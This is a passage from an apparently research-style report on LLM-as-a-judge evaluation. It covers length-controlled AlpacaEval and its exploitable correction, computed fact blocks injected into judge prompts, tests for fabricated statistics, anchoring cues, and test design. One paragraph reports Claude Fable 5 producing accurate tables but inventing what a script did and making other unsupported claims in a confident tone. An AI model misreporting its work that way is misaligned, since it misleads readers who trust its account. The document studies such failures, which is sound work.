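A developer can also let the judge score the whole text and then remove the estimated effect of one feature from the score. The best-known example is *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024). In the original AlpacaEval, a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, and the model's score is its average chance of winning. This score was easy to manipulate. The baseline model, a preview version of GPT-4, won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when prompted to be concise, and 64.3% when prompted to give as much detail as possible.

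Dubois and colleagues fit a regression to the judge's verdicts, with the probability of a win given by

$$P = \text{logistic}\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi \tanh\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s} + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\gamma_x\right).$$

The terms in $\theta$ represent the general quality of the model $m$ and the baseline $b$. The lengths of their answers are $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference. The last term allows for instructions that are unusually hard or easy. Because $\tanh$ levels off, a huge difference in length has little more effect than a large one. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate.

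Suppose the quality terms add up to 0.2, the instruction term is zero, $\phi$ is 0.8, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer. The length term is then about 0.61, and the predicted chance of winning is 69%, compared with 55% without the length term. The judge receives no length figure and no request to ignore length, because the correction happens after judging.

The correction narrowed the baseline model's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. Across 38 models, the correlation with the rankings in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous answers, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the evidence for this improvement was only suggestive ($p = 0.07$).

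A correction can also create a new way to inflate the score. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where they were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the losses to length, so the correction raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A penalty on large values of $\phi$ reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected score.

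### When length is part of quality

The correction assumes that a longer answer is not better because of what the extra length contains. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show how much can depend on this assumption. Suppose a judge's preference between texts $a$ and $b$ depends on

$$\theta_a - \theta_b + c(x_a - x_b),$$

where $\theta$ is a text's quality, $x$ its length and $c$ the judge's bias towards length. Adding $\delta x$ to every text's quality and subtracting $\delta$ from $c$ leaves every prediction unchanged. The same verdicts therefore fit a biased judge and a fair judge of texts that improve with length, and more comparisons can't separate the two.

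AlpacaEval partly avoids this problem because each model writes answers of many different lengths. A company comparing tutoring sessions would still face it, because each session has only one length and one share of questions.

The correction helps on some data and does harm on other data, and its effect also depends on the judge. On one set of pairs in which the worse answer is superficially attractive, a correction fitted with human labels raised GPT-4o-mini's agreement with those labels from 58% to 86%. On news summaries, where people did give longer texts higher scores, a correction without human labels reduced the share of the best summaries that the ranking found from 52% to 43%. In tests where length was unrelated to quality, five cheaper judges found 20 to 32 percentage points more of the best answers after correction. Most of the strongest judges found them all without correction,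 though these were each tested on only one to three sets.

A few trusted labels can show whether to apply the correction. Xu, Zeng and colleagues apply it only if the corrected ranking agrees with those labels at least as well as the uncorrected ranking does. In their tests, this rule never applied a harmful correction when it had ten or more labels. But with 40 labels, it applied a helpful correction only 59% of the time.

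Human scores also show whether a judge rewards length more than people do. In *Play Favorites* (2025), judges gave longer answers higher scores, but the association almost disappeared once the regression included human scores. The tutorial *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) demonstrates the opposite case with simulated data. It subtracts the human score from the model's score and tests whether the difference rises with length. A developer could run the same test on any judge with a sample of hand-scored texts.

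Researchers have applied the same reasoning to formatting. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five judges chose text with Markdown formatting 73% to 97% of the time, while the study's only two human participants chose it 57% of the time. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyses 137,113 human votes in a French chatbot arena and finds that correcting for length and vocabulary as well as formatting changes the ranking of models further. It also warns that a longer answer may simply be more complete.

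### What a fixed weight cannot take into account

The main objection to all these methods is that a count rarely shows how good a text is, because its meaning depends on context. Eight apologies may be appropriate if a support agent has lost a customer's order, but tiresome if the customer only asked for the opening hours. A fixed penalty for each apology would lower both scores equally.

The fall in the tutor's questions is just as ambiguous. Even if it was good teaching, the code score would still be 0.46, and giving that score more weight would make the mistake worse. The company could remove the penalty when the student's answers are mostly right, but the code would then have to recognise right answers, and it would soon need another exception. For a criterion like this, the figures are more useful in a fact block, where the judge can compare them with what the student was doing.

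The objection is much weaker when the requirement is a measurement. A 620-word essay breaks a 500-word limit however good the extra 120 words are. An agent that must ask permission before it deletes a file has either asked or not. A judge that excuses the violation because the result was good has changed the requirement, and the developer may have chosen a fixed rule to prevent that. The rule can still be bad, and Elkoussy and Perez warn that a harmful procedure is not made safe by perfect compliance. A text can also meet every rule without being good. Findeis and colleagues point out that judging only correctness can miss qualities such as readability.

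The objection also depends on the judge interpreting the context well. A judge might lower the score for the fall in questions in one session but not in a nearly identical one, while a fixed weight would at least produce the same error in both. Over several hundred sessions, errors due to context may largely cancel out, so a company could use a count to compare two tutors even if grading a single session by that count would be unfair. The errors won't cancel out if one tutor mostly teaches advanced students, who need fewer questions.

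## Whether injected facts make judgments more accurate and less fabricated

A judge given computed figures decides how much each one counts towards the score, whereas a fixed formula would set those weights in advance. Correct figures are therefore useful only if the judge handles them well. Little research tests this directly, and the closest studies measure different things.

### Four separate outcomes

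Suppose the judge of the tutoring session receives the fact block and writes: "The share of tutor messages with a question falls from 82% to 38%. The student asks for help about 40 times. Score: 2 out of 5." The fact block supplied the percentages but not the 40 requests for help. A fact block could improve this judgment in four ways:

| Outcome | What to check |
|---|---|
| Copying | Whether the judge repeats 82% and 38% correctly and with the right meaning |
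| Other claims | Whether the student really asked for help about 40 times |
| Agreement | Whether experienced teachers would also give a two |
| Repeatability | Whether the judge gives the same score and figures when it runs again |

A model can report accurate numbers and still fabricate other claims. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) describes a working session in which Claude Fable 5 produced accurate tables from result files but invented a description of what one of the scripts did and made two other unsupported claims. It used the same confident tone throughout, so a reader who had checked the tables would have had no reason to doubt the rest. These claims were not statistics, and we can't tell from one session how often this happens.

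A judge's scores can also be repeatable without matching those of experts. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 score 18 simulated counselling sessions three times each. They measured repeatability with an intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when scores vary between sessions but hardly at all between runs, and found values from 0.33 to 0.96, depending on the model and the aspect of the session being scored. All four models rated the sessions' overall quality higher than a panel of 15 counselling experts did, by 1.2 to 1.9 points on a five-point scale, and high repeatability did not ensure closer agreement with the panel.

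Repeated runs of a judge can agree because they make the same mistake. Mohammadi also tried a majority vote over three runs of the judge that checks each step of a support agent's work. The vote tripled the cost without a measurable gain. Of the 42 invented promises that the vote missed, 32 were missed by all three runs.

Conversely, a judge can often be right and still be inconsistent. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tested a small Qwen model on pairs in which one answer was a deliberately damaged copy of the other. In English, the model chose the better answer 82% of the time, but it gave the same verdict whichever answer came first for only 63% of pairs. The test used ten source texts per language, so these figures are rough.

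A fact block might well make a judge's scores more repeatable, because every run starts from the same figures. But that would not show that the scores had moved closer to the teachers' scores.

### Answering questions from a computed summary

Pakhomov and Nijkamp provide the clearest evidence that computed facts help a model with a very long log. Their program reads an agent's log one record at a time and turns each record into a typed event, such as a message or a tool call. After each event, it updates a running state that includes the agent's goal, the number of turns, the tools and files used, and values found in tool results. It then writes this state as a short text with a heading for each kind of fact.

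They tested the summaries on 12 real logs, 112 megabytes in total, from their own working sessions. A program generated 70 questions of six types:

- What did the user last ask for?
- How many turns has the run had?
- Which tool did the agent use most?
- Which files did it touch?
- What was the last error?
- Which tool calls are still waiting for a result?

Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered from either the summary of computed facts or the last 100,000 characters of the raw log. Sonnet 5 scored 0.87 and Haiku 4.5 scored 0.85 with the summary, while both scored about 0.48 with the raw log. For Sonnet 5, the summaries also reduced the input from 779,000 tokens to 57,000 and the cost from $2.37 to $0.42. Haiku 4.5 with the summaries cost $0.08, about a thirtieth of the cost of Sonnet 5 with the raw log, and scored higher.

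The gain depended on the question. When asked which files the agent had touched, Sonnet 5 scored 0.13 from the raw log and 1.0 from the summary. For the user's last request, the raw log was enough for a score of 0.83, since the request was usually near the end. The summary made no difference on the question about tool calls still waiting for a result, where the right answer was "none" for 11 of the 12 logs and both models scored 0.92 under every condition. Without that question, the gap for Sonnet 5 widens to 0.85 from the summary against 0.39 from the raw log.

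Three features of this test limit how far its results apply to judges. The questions were about fields that the summary lists by name, so a program could have answered nearly all of them correctly without a model. The models also saw only part of the raw log, because the median log was about 6 million tokens long, too long for any of them, whereas a judge can read the whole tutoring conversation. Finally, the models looked up facts and never had to assess quality, such as whether an agent that touched 40 files had been thorough or careless.

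Cutting the log caused only part of the gap. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also tried a compact version of the whole log, which gave the models about eight times as many tokens as the summary did. Sonnet 5 still scored 0.25 lower with this version than with the summary, and it answered none of the questions about the number of turns correctly.

### Using a correct total correctly

The same researchers ran another experiment in which the model had all the information it needed. An agent followed a chain of 120 files, each containing a number and the name of the next file, and had to report the sum. The agent succeeded in 8 of 30 runs when its prompt contained its full history, and in 30 of 30 when the prompt instead contained a computed summary and its last five steps.

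Most of the improvement came from the computed totals. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp removed the totals from the summary but left every number visible, the agent succeeded in only 4 of 10 runs. This fits the earlier OOLONG result with labelled items.

However, an agent also got the right total in all 30 runs without code when it had its full history and was told to write a running note at each step. This cost $0.97 per run instead of $1.59. A judge receives the whole log at once, so it would have to keep such a tally while reading. Still, a fair test of injection should include a judge with this instruction as well as one with no help.

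A correct figure can still lead to a false claim. With an earlier version of the summary, the agent failed in 5 of 30 runs. Each time, the summary gave the correct total, but the agent added a number that the total already included. Once the summary listed which files each total covered, the agent succeeded in repeats of all five failed runs, and in 29 of 30 when Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated the whole set.

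The judge could make the same mistake with the tutoring session. If the fact block gives 93 question messages for the whole session, the judge might notice three questions near the end, add them, and write 96. It would have read the figure correctly but missed that the 93 already included those three.

Code can also supply a wrong figure, which the judge then copies. Double-counting tokens, which Pakhomov and Nijkamp avoided, would have inflated the totals in their logs by about 2 to 3.5 times. A judge given such a total could repeat it exactly in every run, so tests of copying and repeatability would not detect the error.

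### Agreement with human essay scores

Hou and colleagues tested whether computed features bring a judge's scores closer to human scores. They gave the judge an essay, the task the student had answered and a list of features, then asked for an explanation followed by a score. The ten features were:

- words, sentences and nouns
- words that occur only once
- long words
- words outside a list that most fifth-graders know
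- lemmas (dictionary forms, so that "run" and "ran" count as one)
- stopwords (very common words such as "the")
- characters, with and without spaces and punctuation

They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which compares the judge's errors with the errors it would make if its scores were shuffled among the essays. If people gave essay $i$ the score $h_i$ and the judge gave it $j_i$, then for $n$ essays

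$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (h_i - j_i)^2}{\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i \sum_k (h_i - j_k)^2}.$$

The result is 1 when the scores agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no better than shuffled scores would. The formula squares the errors, so one error of two points counts as much as four errors of one point.

Suppose teachers give four essays 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the judge gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. Every score is off by one, so the top of the fraction is 1. The bottom, the average squared difference over all 16 pairings, is 3.5. Kappa is therefore 0.71, even though the judge put the essays in the right order. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026) is about correcting this kind of mismatch in essay scores. A judge that gives all four essays a 3 gets a kappa of 0. So a fact block could raise kappa by improving how the judge orders the essays, or just how it uses the scale.

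Hou and colleagues tested Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, and GPT-4. Their main data set, ASAP, contains essays by students in grades 7 to 10, in eight sets with different tasks. The other, ELLIPSE, contains essays by English learners. These are the kappas:

| Essays | Mistral 7B, no features | Mistral 7B, ten features | GPT-4, ten features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 1 (argument) | 0.254 | 0.423 | 0.285 |
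| ASAP 2 (argument) | 0.474 | 0.483 | 0.592 |
| ASAP 3 (response to a text) | 0.526 | 0.493 | 0.444 |
| ASAP 4 (response to a text) | 0.549 | 0.623 | 0.578 |
| ASAP 5 (response to a text) | 0.506 | 0.511 | 0.620 |
| ASAP 6 (response to a text) | 0.567 | 0.537 | 0.645 |
| ASAP 7 (story) | 0.388 | 0.508 | 0.251 |
| ASAP 8 (story) | 0.367 | 0.360 | 0.491 |
| ASAP average | 0.454 | 0.492 | 0.488 |
| ELLIPSE | 0.454 | 0.468 | 0.345 |

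Adding the features lowered GPT-4's average agreement on ASAP from 0.499 to 0.488. Agreement rose from 0.221 to 0.285 on set 1 but fell from 0.553 to 0.491 on set 8. Hou and colleagues gave no confidence intervals and tested GPT-4 on at most 500 essays per set, so the small drop in the average may be due to chance.

Mistral's average gain on ASAP came from sets 1, 4 and 7. Its score changed little on sets 2, 5 and 8 and fell by about 0.03 on sets 3 and 6. On ELLIPSE, it scored slightly higher with three features (0.481) than with all ten. Even its best ASAP average was below the 0.545 of BERT, a much smaller and older language model that Hou and colleagues had trained on human-scored essays.

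It is also unclear why Mistral improved. Nearly all ten features grow with essay length, so the prompt's hint that higher values go with higher scores may have led Mistral to reward length. That would raise its agreement with human raters wherever they also gave longer essays higher scores. An experiment could test this by giving Mistral false counts. If its scores rose when the prompt overstated an essay's length, the counts would be affecting the scores without giving Mistral accurate information about the essay.

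The experiment did not test for fabrication. The judge wrote an explanation for every score, but Hou and colleagues did not check the explanations for false numbers.

No one appears to have repeated this experiment with newer models, and the result may not hold for them. *Context is Enough* (2025) uses the same ten features to study essays but does not retest the prompt. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* and found that agreement depends heavily on context. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) reports that agreement is specific to the model, the prompt and the institution.

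The study of undergraduate marking also uses a method that would help explain a gain like Mistral's. It computes 33 features of each assignment, including its length, and correlates them with both the human marks and the models' marks. A developer could compute the same correlations for a judge with and without the fact block. If the block made the judge's scores correlate more strongly with length than the teachers' scores do, the judge would be relying too much on length.

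### The nearest tests of fabrication

No published experiment appears to count the false numerical claims in judges' rationales with and without injected facts. The closest comparison concerns explanations of financial recommendations. *VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) used a program to find the best credit cards for a household's spending, then asked a language model to explain the choice. The prompt contained either all the computed evidence and a list of the numbers the model could use, or only the goal, the chosen cards and a few totals.

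The model had to list the numbers in each of its claims, and a program checked them against the computed results. If any claim failed, the model got one chance to correct its answer. These are the claims that still failed the number check after that, over 150 explanations per condition:

| Model | With computed evidence | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 97 (about 10% of claims) | 263 (about 34%) |
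| Llama 3.3 70B | 84 (about 6%) | 334 (about 48%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 (under 0.1%) | 196 (about 25%) |

The percentages are estimates from the pass rates and claim counts that Gupta reports. They matter because the models made more claims when they had the evidence. Sonnet made about 1,840 claims with the evidence and 800 without it. Only one of the 1,840 had a bad number.

Computed evidence seems to have been enough for Sonnet, which had no number failures even before the correction. For GPT-4o mini, much of the improvement came from the correction. Before that step, about 32% of its claims failed the number check with the evidence, nearly the same share as without it. A developer who uses a small judge may therefore need to check its numbers and ask for corrections as well as supply the facts.

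This comparison probably exaggerates what injection would do for a judge. The prompt without evidence still required dollar amounts and earning rates, most of which were unavailable to the model, whereas a judge always has the text and can at least try to count. The check also counted some true claims as failures. It rejected correct values in a different format, such as 2400.0 in place of 2400.00, and would reject a true fact about a card if it was not in the computed results. It could also miss false claims, because it examined only the numbers that the model listed and not the sentences.

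Models can still invent statistics or reverse findings when they have all the facts. *Provenance Before Prose* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared methods for having models write short reports from the same clinical trial results. When the models wrote freely, about 5.9% of the reports contained a harmful fabricated statistic. In a smaller sample of 120 reports, reviewers found that 117 stated a clear direction and that 14 of these (12%) reversed the result, for example by reporting an increase when the trial had found a decrease.

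Fan and colleagues avoided these errors by having code choose the findings and write the numbers and directions, while the model added only the connecting sentences. They found no harmful fabrications in these reports and no reversals in the sample. In a judge's rationale, code could likewise write "The share of questions fell from 82% to 38%" and the judge could explain whether the fall mattered.

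Repeatability also rose. In brain-imaging reports, the numbers in different runs overlapped by 32% when the models wrote freely and by 98.5% when code determined the findings. Fan and colleagues warn that a repeatable report can still be wrong, for example because of a mistake in the original analysis.

Together, these two studies make it plausible that a fact block would reduce a judge's fabrication but not eliminate it. Neither study involved verdicts on a long text. Fan and colleagues did not test a condition without the facts, so their results can't show how much the facts helped.

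### Why flag rates need clean controls

A developer may want to know whether a fact block helps the judge notice faults, as well as whether it reduces false numbers. The developer can plant faults in some texts and count how many the judge flags with and without the block. A higher count with the block does not prove that the judge has become better at noticing faults, because a judge that became more suspicious of every text would also flag more of them.

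Mohammadi avoids this problem by pairing each faulty agent run with the clean run from which it was made. Let $f_i$ be 1 if the judge flags faulty run $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $c_i$ be the same for its clean version. Over $n$ pairs, the paired discrimination is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f_i - c_i).$$

A judge that flags every faulty run and no clean run gets 1. A judge that flags everything gets 0.

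Paired discrimination can be much lower than the ordinary flag rate. An 8-billion-parameter judge flagged 99% of the faulty runs and would have looked excellent without controls, but it also flagged all 100 clean runs, and its paired discrimination was −0.01. The 14-billion-parameter judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged 61% of faulty runs, but its paired discrimination was 0.16.

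Flag rates can change even when the judge receives no new information. For the four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, this judge's flag rates ranged from 34% to 76% before an update to the software that ran the model, and from 20% to 26% after it. Paired discrimination was necessarily zero both times, because the judge was given the same text for the faulty and clean runs. Someone who had added a fact block at the same time as the update could easily have attributed the drop to the block.

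For the tutoring company, suppose the fault is a tutor who takes over the student's work. The company edits the last third of 100 good sessions to introduce this fault, keeps the originals, and computes a new fact block for each edited version. It might get these invented results:

| | Edited sessions flagged | Original sessions flagged | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without facts | 50 | 40 | 0.10 |
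| With facts | 80 | 70 | 0.10 |

The fact block raises the judge's flag rate on faulty sessions by 30 percentage points, but only by making the judge stricter. The judge is no better at telling faulty sessions from good ones.

The number of clean texts also matters. Even the judge that checked each step, which raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs, could have an actual false-alarm rate as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if only 5% of real runs were faulty, nearly half of its flags could be false alarms.

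### Designing a direct test

A direct test of fabrication would give the same judge the same texts under four conditions. For the tutoring sessions, these could be:

| Condition | What the prompt adds | What it helps to find out |
|---|---|---|
| No facts | Nothing | How often the judge invents statistics by itself |
| True facts | The fact block described earlier | Whether relevant facts reduce false claims |
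| Irrelevant facts | True figures of no use for the rubric, such as commas per message | Whether any block of numbers has the same effect |
| Altered facts | The fact block with some values changed, such as 58% in place of 38% | Whether the judge checks the figures against the text |

The irrelevant facts should match the true ones in length and layout. If both reduced false claims equally, the cause would be something other than the information, such as the judge writing more cautiously when given a formal table. The altered facts also test for anchoring by showing whether a false number changes the score.

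Every condition should use the same instructions, for example "Give a figure only if you can support it", so that differences in instructions don't affect the comparison. Mohammadi found that instructions can change a judge's accuracy even when it sees the same text. On faults that left the reply unchanged, a judge that saw every step reached a paired discrimination of 0.69 when told to judge the reply, and 1.00 when told to check each step. A fifth condition could ask the judge to keep a written tally, since that worked very well for Pakhomov and Nijkamp's agent.

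A program would then check every count, rate and trend in the rationales. It needs many more measurements than the fact block contains, because the most interesting claims are those the block did not supply. For each claim, it should record the speaker, the feature, the part of the session and the value. It would record "The student asks for help about 40 times" as student, requests for help, whole session, 40. Since recognising a request for help takes judgment, people would have to label those messages first. Claims that no one can check should go in a category separate from true and false claims.

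*Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of papers written by AI research agents, argues that checking only whether a value is present misses the most important errors, because a real number may be attached to the wrong thing. Fan and colleagues give an example in which FActScore, an automatic measure of factual accuracy, gave full marks to a trial report that reversed the result. The report got that score because it reused numbers from the source.

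Arithmetic alone can expose some false percentages. The GRIM test, which *Beyond fabrication* lists among older checks on published statistics, detects averages that are impossible for the stated sample size. Similarly, a claim that a figure is exactly 65% of 50 messages must be false, because 65% of 50 is 32.5. This check requires only the number of messages, but it doesn't work on a rounded figure such as "about 65%".

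People should also review a sample of claims without knowing which condition they came from. When three people reviewed 25 claims from Gupta's experiment, all three accepted four claims that the program had rejected, mainly because the program mishandled differences in number format. Such a bug could favour the condition with facts, because a judge that copies numbers from the block of facts will also copy their format.

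Another judge would be a poor substitute for these checks. When Gupta asked GPT-4o which of two explanations was more useful, without showing it the evidence, it chose the one it saw first 83% of the time. When its choice did not depend on the order, it usually preferred the explanation written without the computed evidence.

The results should include both the number of false claims per rationale and their share of all claims. Suppose a judge without facts makes two numerical claims, one of them false. With facts, it copies nine correct figures from the supplied facts and makes the same false claim. The share of false claims falls from 50% to 10%, but the reader still gets one invented statistic. Reporting copied figures separately from the judge's other claims would show this.

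The company can use the same runs to measure the other outcomes. If teachers score each session once, the company can compare how closely the judge agrees with them in each condition. Running the judge several times on each prompt shows whether its scores and figures are repeatable.

### How many claims the test needs

Suppose 20% of the judge's numerical claims are false without facts, and the company wants to be able to detect a fall to 10%. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size, the number of claims needed in each condition is about

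$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.9)}{(0.2 - 0.1)^2} = 196.$$

About 200 claims per condition would therefore be enough if the claims were independent. Detecting a smaller effect, such as a fall from 20% to 15%, would take about 900.

Claims from the same rationale are not independent. A judge that misreads who is speaking may get every figure wrong in that session. If each rationale contains $m$ claims and the correlation between claims in the same rationale is $\rho$, the company has to multiply the number of claims by

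$$1 + (m - 1)\rho.$$

With five claims per rationale and an assumed correlation of 0.3, this factor is 2.2, so the company needs about 431 claims per condition, or 87 sessions. A pilot would be needed to measure the actual correlation.

Clustering can also come from how researchers build the test. Mohammadi planted an invented promise in 50 runs but used only four different sentences. The judge that checked each step caught one of these sentences in all 8 runs that contained it, but caught the other three in only 1 of the remaining 42 runs. The 50 runs therefore provided little more variety than four examples. A test of tutoring sessions should use many different tutors and subjects, and should not count repeated runs on one session as new sessions.

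Using the same 87 sessions in all four conditions partly cancels out differences between sessions, so fewer may be needed. The judge would run 348 times and read about 5.6 million tokens of transcript, less than the median log in Pakhomov and Nijkamp's collection. Labelling requests for help and other features by hand would probably cost more than running the judge.

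## How injected numbers can mislead a judge

A fact block could remove every fabricated statistic from a judge's rationales and still make its verdicts worse. The judge might give a figure more weight than it deserves. The figure might be exact but measure the wrong thing, or it might be false. A judge with a list of figures might stop looking for anything that isn't on the list. Researchers have tested some of these risks on judges, but support for the rest comes from argument or from studies of other uses of language models.

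### Cues that move a verdict

The cleanest way to measure anchoring is to use a cue that has no value as evidence, because any shift it causes must be an error. Tapwal and colleagues did this with five small judges (7 to 9 billion parameters) and a set of 1,000 summaries. The judge compared two summaries of one document. A label on each gave its source as either a language model or an older program that picks out sentences. There were five conditions:

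- Blind: no labels.
- True: the correct labels.
- Flipped: the labels swapped.
- Placebo: a credible-looking badge that carried no information.
- Reveal-after: swapped labels first, then the correct ones once the judge had given a verdict.

Most comparisons used two paraphrases by the same model. The two were equally good, so "true" and "flipped" were opposite ways of labelling them.

Tapwal and colleagues also compared three procedures. In the simplest, the judge gave a verdict and a short explanation. In another, it first considered accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In the last, Proof-Before-Preference, it wrote notes on each criterion with quotations, could not change the notes afterwards, and had to score the summaries from the notes alone. These are the ranges across the five judges:

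| Measure | Direct verdict | Criteria first | Evidence first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal summaries called a tie, no labels | about 0% | 71–84% | 82–94% |
| Share of movement towards the label's side, true labels | 1.00 | 0.91–1.00 | 0.00–0.77 |
| Verdicts changed after the labels were corrected | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
| Extra verdicts for a summary padded with repetition | 4–11 points | 9–14 points | 0–2 points |

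The second row shows the direction of the movement, not its size. A judge that changed only one verdict in a hundred would still get 1.00 if that change was towards the label. Direct judges hardly moved towards the flipped labels, so they did not simply prefer one kind of source. The padding figures are easier to interpret and show that asking for criteria first made judges more susceptible.

Even when the verdict stayed the same, about 43% of Mistral 7B's explanations and 25% to 35% of Llama 3.1 8B's used language that fitted the label, compared with at most 10% for the other three judges. Tapwal and colleagues also report that the wording of the explanations changed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (opposite). This seems implausibly large for two explanations of the same verdict, so it is more credible that the wording changed than that it changed this much.

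A made-up earlier score can lower the scores a judge gives. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In some prompts, they described the text as a revision and gave an earlier score, which was really a random number below 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average when shown this number. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama 3.1 8B's hardly changed. With 4 as the pass mark, Claude's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points.

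The judges' scores did not always move towards the number they were shown. On one creative writing task, GPT-4.1 averaged 5.00 without the added text, 4.80 when told only that the text was a revision, and 4.36 when given an earlier score. It made almost no difference whether that earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. On a summary, however, GPT-4.1's score rose by about 0.27 for each extra point in the earlier score. With a warning to disregard earlier scores, its score no longer rose in this way, but the overall drop stayed at about 0.4 to 0.5 points. A developer who compared only high and low earlier scores would have concluded that the warning worked. The experiment did not test an irrelevant number in the same layout, so it can't separate the effect of the number from that of the text around it.

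Official-looking information in a fact block can likewise change a verdict even when it is irrelevant, and the judge may rewrite its reasons to fit. The risk is probably greatest for figures that resemble a score, such as a reference range from earlier sessions. The shifts above don't estimate the harm from a fact block, though, because a judge that lowers a tutoring score from three to two when told that questions fell from 82% to 38% may be correcting a mistake.

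Recording evidence first can also be used here. The judge would read the transcript, write notes with message numbers, and see the fact block only when the notes were final. It could then use the figures without choosing its quotations to match them. The evidence for this is limited, because Tapwal and colleagues tested only small models on summaries and gave no confidence intervals. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) also gives evidence against relying on it. It tested judges of whether database entries had been matched correctly. Even with an eight-step procedure that locked the evidence, the judges often failed to tell right matches from wrong ones. Flipping the visible label moved their scores by more than two points in 53% to 99% of pairs.

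### An exact count of the wrong thing

The tutoring fact block reports 93 messages with a question mark out of 150, or 62%. Suppose that in 30 of these the only question is "Does that make sense?" A student can answer "yes" without having understood anything, so these messages do little to draw out the student's thinking. The share that matters for the rubric is then

$$\frac{93 - 30}{150} = \frac{63}{150} = 42\%.$$

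The code has made no mistake, but 62% overstates what the rubric is about by 20 percentage points. The trend can be wrong too, depending on where the 30 messages are:

| | Messages 1–50 | Messages 51–100 | Messages 101–150 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any question mark | 41 (82%) | 33 (66%) | 19 (38%) | 93 (62%) |
| Real questions, if the 30 are mostly early | 19 (38%) | 27 (54%) | 17 (34%) | 63 (42%) |
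| Real questions, if the 30 are mostly late | 38 (76%) | 24 (48%) | 1 (2%) | 63 (42%) |

If most of the 30 come early, the tutor asks real questions about as often at the end as at the start, and the fall in the count reflects a change in a verbal habit. If most come late, the tutor has almost stopped asking real questions. The fact block is the same in both cases. A judge could tell them apart by reading the messages, but if it has been told not to count for itself, it has little reason to question the figure.

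Software security has a similar problem. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) compared code analysers' warnings with the results of security tests. On one benchmark, between 62% and 87% of working programs failed at least one security test, but the analysers flagged only 4% to 6%. The line "Analyser warnings: 0" in a fact block would be accurate for nearly all the insecure programs, but a judge might easily take it as a sign that they are safe.

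A more careful definition solves part of the problem. The program can count "Does that make sense?" and similar phrases separately, and the fact block can call the feature "messages with a question mark" instead of "engagement". No definition will cover every case, so someone should also pick a few sessions and read the messages behind the figure. In this example, reading the 93 messages would reveal the problem in minutes.

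The wording around a number can also mislead the judge. The essay-scoring prompt told the judge to associate higher values with higher scores, which turned a statistical tendency into almost a rule. With that wording, the judge would give the tutor credit for every "Does that make sense?"

Even a feature that does predict quality can mislead a judge that is already better than the feature. Suppose the judge picks the better of two sessions a share $a$ of the time. The wording makes it choose the session with the higher number in a share $k$ of comparisons, and the higher number belongs to the better session a share $q$ of the time. If those comparisons are typical, its new accuracy is

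$$(1-k)a + kq.$$

This is an improvement only if $q$ is greater than $a$. With $a = 75\%$, $q = 65\%$ and $k = 40\%$, accuracy falls to 71%, although the feature is right much more often than chance. This might be one reason features helped Mistral 7B with essays more than they helped GPT-4.

The formula is a theoretical argument, but experiments on other cues show the same dependence. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, had judges choose between two pieces of code and added cues to the prompt without changing the code. Several cues raised accuracy when they favoured the correct piece and substantially lowered it when they favoured the other. "Higher is better" wording would therefore look helpful on a test set where the longer text, or the one with more questions, is usually the correct choice, and the harm would appear only on other texts.

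### Errors that every verdict shares

Sometimes the figure itself is wrong. A parser may assign some of the tutor's messages to the student, or skip the messages after a break. A definition can also go out of date. If the company redesigns its app so that the tutor writes "Choose the next step" above a row of buttons, the old code will count fewer questions for every tutor from that day on. The double-counted tokens in agent logs came from a similar mismatch between code and data.

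Because every run starts from the same false figure, agreement between runs can rise while accuracy falls. Suppose that a judge gives the teachers' score with probability $a$ and one particular wrong score otherwise. Two independent runs then agree with probability

$$a^2 + (1-a)^2.$$

When the judge is right in 70% of runs, two runs agree 58% of the time. If a false figure leads the judge to the wrong score in 95% of runs, agreement rises to about 90%, the same as if it were right in 95% of runs.

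A judge could limit the damage from wrong figures by checking them against the text. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested this with models that judged whether a function was vulnerable to attack, using its code and notes from an analysis program. The functions came in pairs, one vulnerable and one repaired. Some notes were true. Others described a missing safety check as present (false assurances) or an existing check as missing (false alarms). A model could refute either kind of false note by reading the code.

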